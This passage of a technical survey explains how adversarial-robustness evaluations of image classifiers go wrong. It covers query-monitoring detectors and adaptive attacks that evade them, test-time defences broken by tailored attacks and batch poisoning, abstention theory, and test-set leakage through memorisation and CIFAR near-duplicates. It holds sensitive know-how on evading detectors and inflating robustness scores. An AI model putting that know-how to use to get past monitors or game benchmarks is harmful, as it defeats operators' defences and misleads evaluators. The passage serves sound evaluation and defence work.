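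$$\alpha^{det}\;\le\;\frac{1}{\Gamma(d/2)}\;\gamma\!\left(\frac d2,\;\frac12\left(\frac{K_U}{K_L}\cdot\frac{M_{\mathcal D}}{\beta}\cdot\frac{1}{1-\alpha^{fp}}\right)^{2}\right).$$

Here $\Gamma$ is the gamma function and $\gamma$ is the lower incomplete gamma function. The right-hand side is the probability that the noise has length at most $\frac{K_U}{K_L}\cdot\frac{M_{\mathcal D}}{1-\alpha^{fp}}$. This probability falls when the attacker uses more noise, and rises when the operator accepts more false positives or when harmless images are further apart.

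The formula gives the direction of the trade-off but is too loose to predict a detection rate. Suppose two CIFAR-10 images are on average 15 apart, with colour values from 0 to 1, and $K_U=K_L$, which makes the limit tightest. Noise with $\beta=0.01$ has a length of about 0.55, far less than 15, so the formula only limits the detection rate to at most 100%. The limit drops to 50% only when $\beta$ reaches about 0.27, or 69 of the 255 colour levels. Accepting 1% false positives instead of none barely changes these limits.

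Stronger evidence comes from experiments by Hooda and colleagues, who varied the thresholds of Blacklight and PIHA. They compared the false positive rate on samples of up to a million images with the detection rate on noisy copies. A higher detection rate always came with more false positives, and this trade-off worsened as the noise grew. More noise also makes the attacker's gradient estimate less accurate and each step less useful. Such detectors therefore force an attacker to search less efficiently, which is consistent with the modest extra effort that Feng and colleagues measured.

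The false-positive rate in the formula applies to one pair of images, whereas a working system compares each query with every image in its store. If the store holds a million unrelated images and the operator wants no more than 0.1% of harmless queries to match any of them, the rate per pair can be at most about one in a billion.

### Looking for patterns across many queries

Li and colleagues replied to the adaptive attack with a detector that judges groups of queries. Query Provenance Analysis links each new query to the most similar earlier one, provided they share enough hashes, and gives the link a weight equal to the share of hashes they have in common. The links join related queries into graphs, and each graph $G$ gets an anomaly score, the sum of its weights:

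$$\mathrm{PAS}(G)=\sum_{e\in G} w_e.$$

Suppose an attacker sends 200 queries, each sharing only 20% of its hashes with its nearest neighbour. Blacklight, which needs about half to match, would let them all through. But summing the weights of the 199 links gives the attack a score of about 40, while two harmless photographs that happen to share 40% of their hashes score only 0.4. Averaging the weights instead would make the harmless pair look more suspicious than the attack.

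A statistical outlier test flags graphs with unusually high scores. A neural network then examines the shape of each flagged graph, because an attack tends to produce bursts of similar queries around a point that gradually moves. Without the neural network, the false-positive rate in one set of tests rose from almost zero to 5.29%. The system considers only graphs of more than 15 queries, keeps the 20 highest-scoring graphs in memory, moves the rest to disk and clears everything once a day.

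Li and colleagues tested the system against Feng and colleagues' adaptive attack. The average success rate across all attacks and datasets was 4.08%, compared with 77.63% against Blacklight and 87.72% against PIHA. The highest rates against the system were 20% for Square Attack and 18% for another attack, both on CIFAR-10, because these attacks sometimes finished within ten queries, before a detectable pattern had formed.

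This adaptive test was of limited strength. Li and colleagues apparently copied the success rates for Blacklight and PIHA from Feng and colleagues instead of rerunning those attacks, since the figures are identical on all three shared datasets. They tested their own system with the attack's default settings, and the attack's inventors had developed it against detectors that judge one query at a time. They also trained the neural network on examples from the attack algorithms they later used in the tests. They argue that pausing an attack for a long time would not evade the system. An attack built around the anomaly score and the graph shapes would be a harder test.

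### Misleading the attacker

Another reply is to hide the rejections. *The Adaptive Arms Race* (Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues, 2023) proposes a defence that answers a suspicious query with the second most likely label, so the attacker cannot easily tell that the defence has intervened. It uses only the images, not the accounts that sent them. It encodes each query and treats it as hostile if it lies within a certain distance of the last query it flagged. The defence learns to set this distance by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by rewards.

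They tested their defence adaptively by training attackers in the same way, so that attack and defence could each adjust to the other. They report that their attackers got past Blacklight without relying on rejections, which suggests that hiding the rejections would not have protected it. Their defence fully withstood Feng and colleagues' attack, but this is weaker evidence than the tests against trained attackers, because Feng and colleagues' attack depends on rejections that this defence never sends. From the experiments with trained attackers, they conclude that a defence with fixed behaviour will eventually lose to an attacker who learns, so the defence has to keep learning too.

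False answers also have drawbacks. A customer who gets a wrong label may believe it, whereas one whose query is rejected knows that something went wrong and can complain. Feng and colleagues point out that random labels can also let an attacker succeed without changing the image, since sending the same photograph twice may produce a wrong answer. They add that an attacker may be able to recognise random answers from their distribution.

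False answers also complicate the score, because an image may get a wrong label only while the defence is giving them. A tester should therefore record two results for each finished image, one from the live system and one from the underlying classifier with no query history. The second shows whether the image would still fool the classifier after a reset.

### What an evaluation should report

The same questions arise with account monitoring for chatbots. For an image classifier with a memory, an evaluation needs at least the following:

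- The success rate at several query budgets, together with the number of accounts, the time and the money that a successful attack takes. If the test stops at the first rejection, the evaluation must say so and give a second figure for attackers who carry on.
- The size of the store, what was in it at the start, when the operator empties it, whether accounts share it and how much other traffic was running.
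- What the attacker sees when the defence intervenes, and whether the attacks in the test made use of that information.
- False positives per query and per customer, measured on traffic like the operator's own, including repeated uploads and video frames if customers send them.
- The robust accuracy of the underlying classifier under white-box and transfer attacks, as separate figures, because the memory does nothing against an attacker who sends one finished image.

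## Models that change with the inputs they receive

A query monitor watches the traffic but leaves the classifier alone. Other defences change the classifier, or the image on its way in, each time something arrives. They follow three designs:

- Resetting defences run an optimisation for each prediction, on the image or on the network's weights, and discard the result before the next one.
- Continual learners keep their updates, so the model that answers the tenth query has already adapted to the first nine.
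- Batch-dependent models process many inputs together, and each answer depends on the whole group. Some recompute internal statistics over the batch. Others use transductive learning, which means that they train on the unlabelled test inputs before labelling them.

Only continual learners are stateful, because resetting defences and batch-dependent models that start afresh with each batch retain nothing from earlier queries. Real systems combine these designs. Tent, for example, which adapts models to blurred or noisy photographs, recomputes batch statistics and also carries its weight updates over to the next batch.

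### Attacks aimed at the wrong model

The easiest way to test a resetting defence is to attack the original network, then run the resulting adversarial images through the defended one. This transfer attack shows only whether the defence disrupts images made for a different model.

AutoAttack makes the problem worse because it returns the original image when it finds no adversarial example. If the original network is robust, the tester therefore scores the defence mostly on clean images. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) measured this effect in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*. They tested SODEF, which passes a network's features through a differential equation designed to settle back after small disturbances. The network alone had 53.9% robust accuracy. Adding SODEF appeared to raise this to 60.9% on images transferred from AutoAttack. When they instead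 transferred the images with the highest loss, whether or not these had fooled the original network, accuracy with SODEF was 52.2%.

Attacking the full defence is harder because its correction depends on the image. Suppose the defence adds a correction $c(x)$ before classifying, and let $g$ be the gradient of the loss at the corrected image. The gradient that the attacker needs is

$$\nabla_x L\big(f(x+c(x)),y\big)=\Big(I+\frac{\partial c}{\partial x}\Big)^{\!\top} g.$$

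Testers often drop $\partial c/\partial x$, as BPDA with the identity function does, because $c(x)$ may take dozens of optimisation steps to compute. If the correction cancels some changes but not others, the gradient without this term can steer the attack towards changes that the defence will cancel.

ATLD+ makes its correction in a single step, so Croce and colleagues could compute gradients directly through it. Their attack reduced robust accuracy from the claimed 65.07% to 12.6%. For SOAP, which purifies each image at eleven strengths with five steps each, they averaged the gradients over the partly purified images. This pushed the whole purification path towards a wrong label and reduced robust accuracy from 51.02% to 3.7%. SOAP's original tests had contained a warning sign, since a one-step attack often did better than PGD.

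### Nine defences against their own base models

Croce and colleagues re-evaluated nine defences on CIFAR-10, using an attack built for each one. The perturbation limit was 8/255, except for closed-loop control, where it was 2/255. The cost column compares the time the network takes for one prediction with and without the defence.

| Defence | What it changes | Cost | Claimed | Re-measured | Base network alone |
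|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODEF | Features | 2× | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| Closed-loop control | Activations | 59× | 50% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| Hedge defence | Image | 46× | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| Anti-adversaries | Image | 8× | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| SOAP | Image | 518× | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| ATLD+ | Image | 4× | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% |
| AID-purifier | Image | 40× | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
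| Natural supervision | Image | 407× | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| ADP | Image | 176× | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% |

Every defence was less robust than claimed. None of the five built on an already robust network made it more robust, and four scored lower than the network alone. Three of those four drops are two points or less, so they are weak evidence that the defences do harm, but the results are good evidence that the claimed gains did not exist. Only ADP, a purification defence, substantially protected a weak network, and it gave less protection than ordinary adversarial training.

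The figure for closed-loop control needs a caveat because Croce and colleagues had to train their own version, which scored 34.5%, not 50%, under the original kind of transfer attack. Using an approximate gradient through the defence reduced the score to 9.5%, and a stronger version of PGD reduced it to 5.6%. The defence's developers had argued that such an attack was infeasible.

The anti-adversary defence moves each image in whatever direction raises the network's confidence in the label it already predicts. This almost never changes the label, so the defence could not have worked as claimed. The extra confidence only masks the gradients and hampers attacks that rely on confidence scores. RayS, an attack that uses only predicted labels, reduced accuracy to 66.6% with and without the defence. Transferred adversarial images reduced it to 63.7% in both cases.

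In the natural-supervision defence, the other images in a batch can affect the score. The defence repairs an image partly by contrasting it with other images, which the released code takes from the same batch, where the attacker has altered every image. Under transferred attacks, this version scored 63.9%, 4.5 points above the base network. When Croce and colleagues drew the contrasting images from a separate set that the attacker could not alter, that gain disappeared.

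### How neighbours change a label

Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale an internal value $z$ to

$$z_{\text{out}}=\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

Batch normalisation normally uses a mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ recorded in training. Test-time batch normalisation computes them from the current batch instead, which helps when, for example, all the test photographs are darker than the training images.

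Suppose a network labels an image "deer" if $z_{\text{out}}$ is positive and "truck" otherwise. The deer photograph has $z=3$ and arrives with three other images. Only the last of those three images changes in the second row of the table.

| Values of $z$ in the batch | $\mu$ | $\sigma$ | Deer photograph's $z_{\text{out}}$ | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 2, 2 | 2 | 0.71 | 1.41 | deer |
| 3, 1, 2, 10 | 4 | 3.54 | −0.28 | truck |

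Nobody touched the deer photograph. A standard robustness test would miss this, because it alters only the image it scores.

Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, exploited this effect by using PGD to alter a few images in a batch of 200 until the network gave a chosen wrong label to someone else's unaltered image. They tested six adaptation methods on versions of standard datasets with added noise, blur or snow. With ten malicious images, or 5% of the batch, the attack succeeded at least 92.8% of the time on ImageNet but only 23% to 26% on CIFAR-10. With 40 malicious images, success on CIFAR-10 rose to between 83% and 93%. In a separate attack meant to cause errors on all the harmless images, 20 malicious ImageNet images raised the error rate on the harmless ones from 48% to 79%.

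These tests assume a strong attacker who knows the model's weights and can read the other images in the batch. But the attack exploited only the batch statistics and did not account for the weight updates that five of the six methods make. With five malicious images on ImageNet, it succeeded 80.8% of the time against the method that only recomputes statistics and 57.9% of the time against one that also updates weights. The lower rate may be partly due to this omission, which is also why Wu and colleagues mostly tested their countermeasures on the statistics-only method.

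One countermeasure mixes the training and test statistics, using $\bar\mu=\tau\mu_{\text{train}}+(1-\tau)\mu_{\text{test}}$ for the mean and the same formula for the variance. In the example, if the training mean is 2 and $\tau=0.6$, the mixed mean is $0.6\times2+0.4\times4=2.8$, and the network again classifies the deer photograph correctly. On ImageNet, this setting combined with an adversarially trained network cut the success rate of 20 malicious images to about 20%, with little loss of accuracy on harmless images. An attacker who controls more of the batch can still succeed.

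### Attacking a model that has yet to be trained

Transductive defences add a problem of timing, because the model that will judge the attacked images does not exist until the defender has received them. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction*, describe the test as a game. The attacker alters a set of test images within the usual limit, giving $U'$. The defender trains a model $\Gamma(U')$ on them, and a referee scores that model on the same images. The attacker wants

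$$\max_{U'}\;L\big(\Gamma(U'),\,U'\big).$$

$U'$ appears twice, so changing the images also changes the model the attacker has to fool. The attacker knows the training procedure but not the random numbers the defender will draw.

An obvious approach is to attack the current model, let the defence retrain on the result, attack the retrained model and so on. Chen and colleagues call this the fixed point attack. It can cycle without making progress, since images that fool one model need not fool its successor. Their Greedy Model Space Attack (GMSA) keeps every model from the earlier rounds and looks for images that fool all of them, hoping they will also fool the next one. The attacker does all this retraining privately. For the final score, the defender retrains once more with random numbers that the attacker has never seen.

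They tested four defences:

- RMC adjusts the network before each prediction, using the 1,024 most similar examples from an enlarged training set, and keeps the adjustment. It is a continual learner.
- DENT adjusts a few weights to make the network's answers more confident, then returns to the original weights.
- DANN trains a new network on the labelled training data and the attacked test images together, so that its features look alike on both.
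- Transductive adversarial training, which they proposed themselves, repeats adversarial training from scratch with fresh randomness once the test images have arrived.

The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. GMSA has two versions, one that maximises the average loss over the models and one that maximises the lowest loss. The GMSA column uses the better of the two.

| Defence | Base network | AutoAttack, transferred | Fixed point attack | GMSA |
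|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMC, ordinary network | 0.0% | 94.2% | 8.5% | 8.0% |
| RMC, adversarially trained network | 44.3% | 77.9% | 40.8% | 39.6% |
| DENT, strongest network tested | 58.0% | 64.4% | 59.3% | 59.6% |
| DANN | 0.0% | 66.6% | 54.0% | 5.5% |
| Transductive adversarial training | 45.3% | 72.1% | 58.6% | 54.1% |

RMC's developers had attacked the model from one round and submitted the attack images in the next, by which time the model had changed. DENT's developers had reported gains of more than 20 points. Running AutoAttack directly on the defended model does leave 78.8% accuracy, but ordinary PGD on the base network, tuned to produce confident mistakes, reduced this to 59.5%. DANN is the clearest case for attacking many models at once, though the result also depends on the version of GMSA used. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, one version left DANN with 79.4% accuracy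 and the other with 6.2%.

The order of the images also affected DENT's accuracy. DENT starts every batch from the same weights, but its training objective rewards a batch for containing a spread of classes. Chen and colleagues collected up to 256 attacked images, sorted them by label and sent them in batches of 128, so that each batch contained only some of the classes. DENT then scored between 2.5 and 7.7 points below the base network on all seven networks they tried. Their claim that this completely breaks DENT is overstated, because the strongest network still had about 50% accuracy. The result does show that a defence's output for one image can depend on the other images in the batch, even if the defence resets fully between batches.

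Transductive adversarial training reached 54.1% accuracy under attack, nearly nine points above its base network. The gain comes from training the network after the attacker has chosen the images. The attacker prepared images against ten networks trained in the same way, and those images often failed on an eleventh. If the attacker could examine the eleventh network before choosing the images, that network would be no more accurate than an ordinary adversarially trained one, at around 45%. The 54.1% is also an upper bound, since an attacker could train more than ten networks. The defence needs a full training run for every set of images, which in this test meant 110 passes through the training data.

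### What unlabelled test inputs can guarantee

A mathematical result also supports letting the defender look at the test inputs. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) proves a guarantee against an attacker who may submit any input, not just slightly altered ones. The guarantee requires that the classifier be allowed to abstain.

The defence needs the test inputs because an attacker could find one image that the classifier gets wrong and submit it a thousand times with invisible variations. A rule for abstaining that was fixed in advance would treat every copy like the first, but a defender who sees the whole set can notice a suspicious cluster.

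The Rejectron algorithm first trains a classifier $h$ on $n$ labelled examples. The attacker, who knows $h$ and the algorithm, then chooses $n$ test inputs. Rejectron looks for another classifier $c$ of the same type that agrees with $h$ on every training example but disagrees with $h$ on many test inputs. It abstains wherever the two disagree, then searches again among the remaining inputs. It stops when no such $c$ disagrees with $h$ on more than a fraction $\epsilon$ of the test inputs.

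Few errors remain when Rejectron stops. The true labelling rule agrees with $h$ on every training example, so it is one of the candidates for $c$. If $h$ were still wrong on more than a fraction $\epsilon$ of the test inputs, the true rule would disagree with it there, and Rejectron would not have stopped. Rejectron also never abstains on a training example, so it rarely abstains on new inputs from the same source.

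With probability at least $1-\delta$, both the share of test inputs that it answers wrongly and the share of genuine inputs that it would refuse are at most

$$\epsilon^*=\sqrt{\frac{2d}{n}\log_2 2n}+\frac1n\log_2\frac1\delta.$$

Here $d$ is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a type of classifier is. For $d=10$, $\epsilon^*$ is about 6% with 100,000 examples and about 2% with a million. If $d$ is a million, which is modest for a neural network, reducing $\epsilon^*$ to 10% takes about 6.7 billion labelled examples and as many test inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues show that no algorithm can do much better in general.

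The guarantee assumes that the true rule belongs to the type of classifier the defender is training, and that it is the same in training and in use. The test inputs must also arrive in bulk, and the defender must choose where to abstain after the attacker has finished. Unlike transductive adversarial training, Rejectron needs no secret randomness, and the attacker can work out in advance where it will abstain. But it may refuse every input that the attacker has altered. Under the usual definition of robust accuracy, which counts a refusal as a failure, it could score 0% on attacked images and still satisfy the theorem. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) continues this line of theory and states that its algorithms are likewise not robust to small perturbations, though they may abstain on them.

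Chen and colleagues tried URejectron, a relative of Rejectron that needs no labels, with a deep network on traffic signs. It worked on images from PGD but let through those from another standard attack. It also rejected slightly brightened images wholesale, although the classifier labelled 98.9% of them correctly. Neither result contradicts the theory. The experiment used a simplified version of URejectron with a network far too flexible for the bound to be informative, and the rejection guarantee covers only images from the training distribution, which does not include the brightened ones.

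### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent work on test-time defences has focused on CLIP, a model that classifies images by matching them with text. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) introduced a defence that runs PGD on each incoming image to counter a possible attack. It acknowledges that earlier test-time defences had been bypassed by attacks designed for them. *FPT-Noise* (2025) reports that a similar method raised CLIP's average robust accuracy by 52.41 points. The attack in that test had a perturbation limit of 1/255, an eighth of the usual limit on CIFAR-10, and the attacker knew CLIP's weights but did not know about the defence.

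This is the transfer test that Croce and colleagues showed to be unreliable in 2022. It was still in common use in June 2026, when *Beyond False Stability* (2026) described it as the standard white-box setting for these defences. *Beyond False Stability* argues that the test is realistic because attackers can download CLIP but may not know what an operator has added. Such attackers do exist, but they are not white-box attackers, because they don't know about the defence. The test doesn't measure robustness against an attacker who does.

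Even attackers who are unaware of the defence can defeat some of these defences by using a larger perturbation limit. In tests reported in *ReACT-CLIP* (2026), the accuracy of TTE, an earlier defence, fell to single digits at 4/255 and almost to zero at 16/255. *ReACT-CLIP* proposes a rival defence, so its developers had a reason to show TTE at its worst.

Newer attacks on models that adapt to a stream of inputs need less access than the one by Wu and colleagues. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) describes earlier attacks that did not need to see the victim's data. Those attacks pushed whole classes of images towards one label, which an operator might notice, so the paper proposes an attack that affects only selected inputs. *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) finds that many adaptation methods are weak when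 part of the stream is adversarial because they rely on a prediction made from a single view of each image. It proposes an add-on that strengthens several methods without changing how they update.

### Rules for resets, batches and the last move

RobustBench avoids these problems by banning defences that use optimisation loops, but an evaluator who accepts such a defence must settle three questions before running any attack.

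The tester should first establish whether the model keeps the updates it makes in response to inputs. If the defence is supposed to reset, the tester should confirm this by sending the same image before and after a run of other inputs, with the random seed fixed. If it keeps its updates, the tester should search for adversarial images on a private copy that can be reset, as with any stateful defence, and report the live model's state and the order in which it received the finished images. The tester should also measure accuracy on clean images after the attack, because the attack may harm later users.

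A report should also state the batch size, how many of the images the attacker controls, and whether the attacker can see the rest. It should give scores for shuffled batches, for batches sorted by class, and for harmless images that share a batch with malicious ones. If the system can run on one image at a time, the report should include that score too.

Whether the attacker or the defender moves last matters most, so testers must report whether the model adapts after the attacker has committed to the images, whether the attacker can query or copy the adapted model, and whether a failed attack can be sent again. If the attacker can see the adapted model and respond before it changes again, the tester should attack that model as a fixed classifier. If the defender moves last, the tester should simulate the retraining many times when building the attack, as GMSA does, and score the attack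 on a newly retrained model.

In every case, the base network also needs testing with strong attacks of its own. Croce and colleagues recommend transferring the highest-loss images from these attacks to the defended model, and running black-box attacks on both models. An attack tailored to the defence should do better than the transferred images. The tailored attack in the original tests of AID-purifier did not, but a later one reduced robust accuracy to 43.8%, compared with 56.0% under the transferred images.

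## Whether memorised data spoils a held-out test

Even a classifier that never changes can get a misleading robustness score if it has memorised the test images, that is, stored those particular examples instead of learning a rule that carries over to new ones. Developers can detect memorisation of the training images with a held-out test set, which they keep out of training and use only to measure performance, but they cannot use that set to detect memorisation of the test images themselves.

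### A lookup table with perfect robust accuracy

Suppose a developer stores the 10,000 public CIFAR-10 test images $x_i$ with their labels $y_i$. When an image $x$ arrives, the defence looks for a stored image within the allowed distance $\varepsilon$ and returns its label. If it finds none, it passes $x$ to an ordinary undefended network $h$:

$$f(x)=\begin{cases}y_i & \text{if } D(x,x_i)\le\varepsilon \text{ for some } i,\\ h(x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

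An attacker who starts from $x_i$ can only produce images $x'$ within $\varepsilon$ of it, so the defence always finds $x_i$. It could return a wrong label only if $x'$ were also within $\varepsilon$ of a stored image $x_j$ with a different label. In that case

$$D(x_i,x_j)\le D(x_i,x')+D(x',x_j)\le 2\varepsilon.$$

If all stored images with different labels are more than $2\varepsilon$ apart, this cannot happen, and the robust accuracy is exactly 100%. At the usual limit of 8/255, two images are far enough apart if at least one of their 3,072 colour values differs by more than 16 levels. Almost any two photographs of different things meet this condition. The table takes about 31 megabytes.

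On a new deer photograph, the defence behaves just like the undefended network, with roughly 95% accuracy on clean images and 0% under attack. No attack on the test images within the limit can reveal this, because there are no adversarial examples near them. Even a mathematical certificate for those images would be valid. The table is also deterministic and keeps no record of queries, so it complies with the 2018 vision challenge's rules against randomness and state.

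A score of 100% would look suspicious, but the developer could store a random 60% of the test images in a lookup table and report a believable 60%. Few people would build such a table on purpose, but a large network whose training data includes test images may come to behave like one.

### Memorised training images

The same table filled with training images would not fool anyone who used a separate test set. These are the robust accuracies of the two versions:

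| Images in the table | On training images | On test images | On new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training set | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Test set | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The general argument is short. Suppose a developer finishes training a classifier $f$, and a tester then draws $n$ test images independently of everything used in training. Let $Z_i$ be 1 if $f$ labels image $i$ correctly under a given attack and 0 otherwise. Each $Z_i$ has an expected value of $R(f)$, the classifier's accuracy on new images under that attack, so

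$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n Z_i\Big]=R(f).$$

This holds for any $f$, even one that has stored every training image. By Hoeffding's inequality, a score on 10,000 test images is within 1.4 percentage points of $R(f)$ at least 95% of the time. An attack that is too weak may still cause error, but memorised training data does not add to it.

Adversarially trained networks memorise heavily. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues, 2019) cites a CIFAR-10 network with nearly 100% robust accuracy on its training images and 46% on test images. The 46% is a fair estimate of its robust accuracy on new images, while the training figure is far too high.

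Memorisation can also make a network less robust on new images. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) trained networks on PGD adversarial examples for much longer than necessary. On CIFAR-10 they made 200 passes through the training data and reduced the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, after 100 and 150 passes. Robust accuracy on the test set peaked at 56.8% soon after the first reduction and fell to 48.6% by the end, although the loss on attacked training images kept decreasing. They call this robust overfitting and found it on every dataset they tried. The table gives test accuracy under an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for the other datasets.

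| Dataset | Robust, at its peak | Robust, at the end | Clean, at the robust peak | Clean, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 61.0% | 54.4% | 89.8% | 90.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 86.1% | 86.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 52.7% | 54.1% |
| ImageNet | 37.3% | 14.5% | 63.0% | 49.5% |

The ImageNet figures come from continuing to train a network that other researchers had released, and they varied widely from one pass to the next. On the three smaller datasets, clean accuracy rose slightly while robust accuracy fell, so a developer who monitored only clean accuracy would miss the problem. Testing on the training images would not reveal it either.

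Network size was not the cause. Rice and colleagues found that wider networks, which can memorise more, had higher robust accuracy on the test set, even though they also lost some of it with long training.

### Choosing when to stop training

The obvious response to robust overfitting is to save checkpoints, which are copies of the network made during training, and keep the most robust one. Many developers chose it by its score on the test set. TRADES, the training method behind the winning entry in the 2018 challenge, had a published robust accuracy of 56.6% on CIFAR-10 with a checkpoint chosen this way. When Rice and colleagues trained it to the end, robust accuracy was 49.4%. They then ran ordinary adversarial training with the same network design and attack, and chose its checkpoint in the same way. It reached 57.7%, so the apparent advantage of TRADES came from stopping at the right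 time.

Choosing a checkpoint by its test score makes the final network depend on the test images, so the argument above, which assumes independence, no longer holds. Suppose 100 checkpoints all have a true robust accuracy of 55%. With 10,000 test images, each score has a sampling error with a standard deviation of about 0.5 points. If these errors were independent, the highest of the 100 scores would be about 1.2 points too high on average. Checkpoints from the same training run share most of their mistakes, so the real bias is smaller.

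A validation set, a third group of images used only for such choices, avoids the bias. Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 of the CIFAR-10 training images for this purpose and trained a smaller network. The checkpoint that did best on the validation images had 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set, compared with 53.3% for the one that did best on the test set. The difference of 0.2 points is well within the margin of error, so choosing by test score did little harm in this case.

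The bias can be larger when scores vary a lot between checkpoints. In another experiment, Rice and colleagues added 500,000 web images to the training data. Robust accuracy averaged 52.9% over the last five passes, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points, and the best checkpoint in the run scored 59.8%. Much of that difference may be real, but they chose the best checkpoint by its test score, so the 59.8% may include some luck.

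### Near-duplicates in CIFAR

A developer can follow all these rules and still train on test images without knowing it. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each have 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Both come from Tiny Images, a collection of about 80 million small pictures gathered automatically through image search engines. The same photograph can appear there several times with a different crop, size or colour balance, so one copy may end up in the training set and another in the test set.

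In *Do we train on test data?*, Barz and Denzler (2019) looked for such pairs. They trained a small network on each dataset and used its internal features to find the training image most similar to each test image. One person then inspected the pairs, starting with the most similar, and stopped after 20 unrelated pairs in a row.

In CIFAR-10, 286 test images had a duplicate in the training set and 39 had one elsewhere in the test set, together 3.25% of the test set. In CIFAR-100, the numbers were 891 and 104, or about 10%. Most were altered copies of the same photograph, and CIFAR-10 had no exact copies. The count depends on the method. Barz and Denzler note that Recht and colleagues put the share of CIFAR-10 test images with a duplicate in the training set at 8%.

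Networks made fewer errors on test images that had a duplicate in the training set than on the test set as a whole. ResNet-110, an ordinary network, mislabelled none of the duplicated images in CIFAR-10, compared with 5.3% of the full test set. On CIFAR-100, it mislabelled 2.9% of the duplicated images and 26.1% of the full set.

Barz and Denzler then replaced the duplicates with new pictures from Tiny Images to create corrected test sets, called ciFAIR. Across six network designs, the average error rate on clean images rose by 0.41 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.73 points on CIFAR-100. The ranking of the networks hardly changed.

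Part of the increase in error on CIFAR-10 probably occurred because the replacement images were harder than average, not because of memorisation. ResNet-110 made about 51 more errors on the corrected test set, all of them on the roughly 325 replacement images. Its error rate on those images was therefore at least 16%, about three times its usual rate. Removing the images with a duplicate in the training set, without replacing them, would have raised its error rate by only about 0.15 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.3 points on CIFAR-100.

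Duplicates could have a larger effect on robust accuracy. Let $d$ be the share of test images with a duplicate in the training set, $b$ the accuracy on those images and $a$ the accuracy on the rest. The measured score is then

$$(1-d)\,a+d\,b \;=\; a+d\,(b-a),$$

so duplicates inflate it by $d(b-a)$. If clean accuracy is already 95%, $b-a$ cannot exceed 5 points. If robust accuracy is 50%, it can be as large as 50 points.

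Barz and Denzler measured only clean accuracy, but the formula gives a limit on the effect under attack. The table uses the peak robust accuracies from Rice and colleagues and shows the worst case, in which the network resists every attack on a duplicate.

| Dataset | Share with a duplicate in the training set | Measured robust accuracy | Accuracy on the other images | Largest possible inflation |
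|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.86% | 56.8% | 55.5% | 1.3 points |
| CIFAR-10, with the higher count | 8% | 56.8% | 53.0% | 3.8 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 8.91% | 28.1% | 21.1% | 7.0 points |

The true effect is probably smaller, because a network that resists attacks on a training image may not resist them on a shifted or recoloured copy. The effect is small on CIFAR-10 compared with the errors that weak attacks cause, but seven points would be a quarter of the score on CIFAR-100.

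### Extra images from the web

Adversarial training improves with more data, and several teams have taken their extra images from Tiny Images. Since CIFAR-10 is a subset of Tiny Images, a developer who does not filter out the test images may train on them. Developers usually label the extra images with an ordinary classifier, but this gives little protection because such a classifier labels about 96% of the test images correctly.

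In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carmon and colleagues removed every extra image within an $\ell_2$ distance of 2000/255 of a CIFAR-10 test image. This threshold corresponds to a root-mean-square difference of about 36 levels in the colour values. It is far larger than the change an attacker is allowed to make, but a copy of a test image shifted by a few pixels can exceed it and pass the filter.

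Uesato and colleagues compared images using GIST descriptors, which summarise an image's layout, and removed about a million that were too close to a test image. They then looked at random samples of the remaining images beside their closest matches in the test set. From the images that passed the filter, they kept those that an ordinary classifier was most confident about in each class.

They also report that robust accuracy was roughly 0.5% to 2% higher in all their experiments in the first version of their paper, when they had removed only exact duplicates. In their main comparison with TRADES, which used networks of the same size, 200,000 extra images raised robust accuracy by 0.77 points, from 52.58% to 53.35%. Leaving the near-duplicates in could have made that gain look two or three times as large.

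Leakage may not explain the whole difference between the two versions. A million removed images is about 100 for every test image, so many of them probably resembled a test image without being copies of it. Some would have been useful training data, and removing them could also have lowered robust accuracy. To separate the two effects, a developer could remove the same number of images that resemble a different set of held-out photographs and measure how far accuracy falls.

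*Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) used the selection process of Carmon and colleagues with a new classifier, again after removing duplicates of the test images. A network trained with the original 500,000 extra images had 58.41% robust accuracy, and using the newly selected 500,000 instead raised this by 0.71 points. Going from 200,000 to 500,000 images added 1.83 points, but a million did no better, probably because more of the added images did not belong to any CIFAR-10 class. In a simple mathematical model by Carmon and colleagues, if only a fraction $\alpha$ of the extra images is relevant, the total number needed grows as $1/\alpha^2$, so a collection that is half irrelevant has to be four times as large as one that is entirely relevant.

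At a much larger scale, duplicates barely affected clean accuracy. *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019) trained its largest image classifier on about 300 million images, after removing fewer than 50,000 that were duplicates or near-duplicates of images in its test sets. In a separate check on networks already trained with the duplicates, it removed the affected images from the test sets, and the scores hardly changed. Robust accuracy, however, leaves much more room for inflation.

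### Generated training images

Developers can also train on images from a generative model, which can leak test data if the generator's own training data contained it. A generator trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set can leak only the near-duplicates of test images already in that set. Web images, however, may include the test photographs themselves, and diffusion models can reproduce some of their training images almost exactly.

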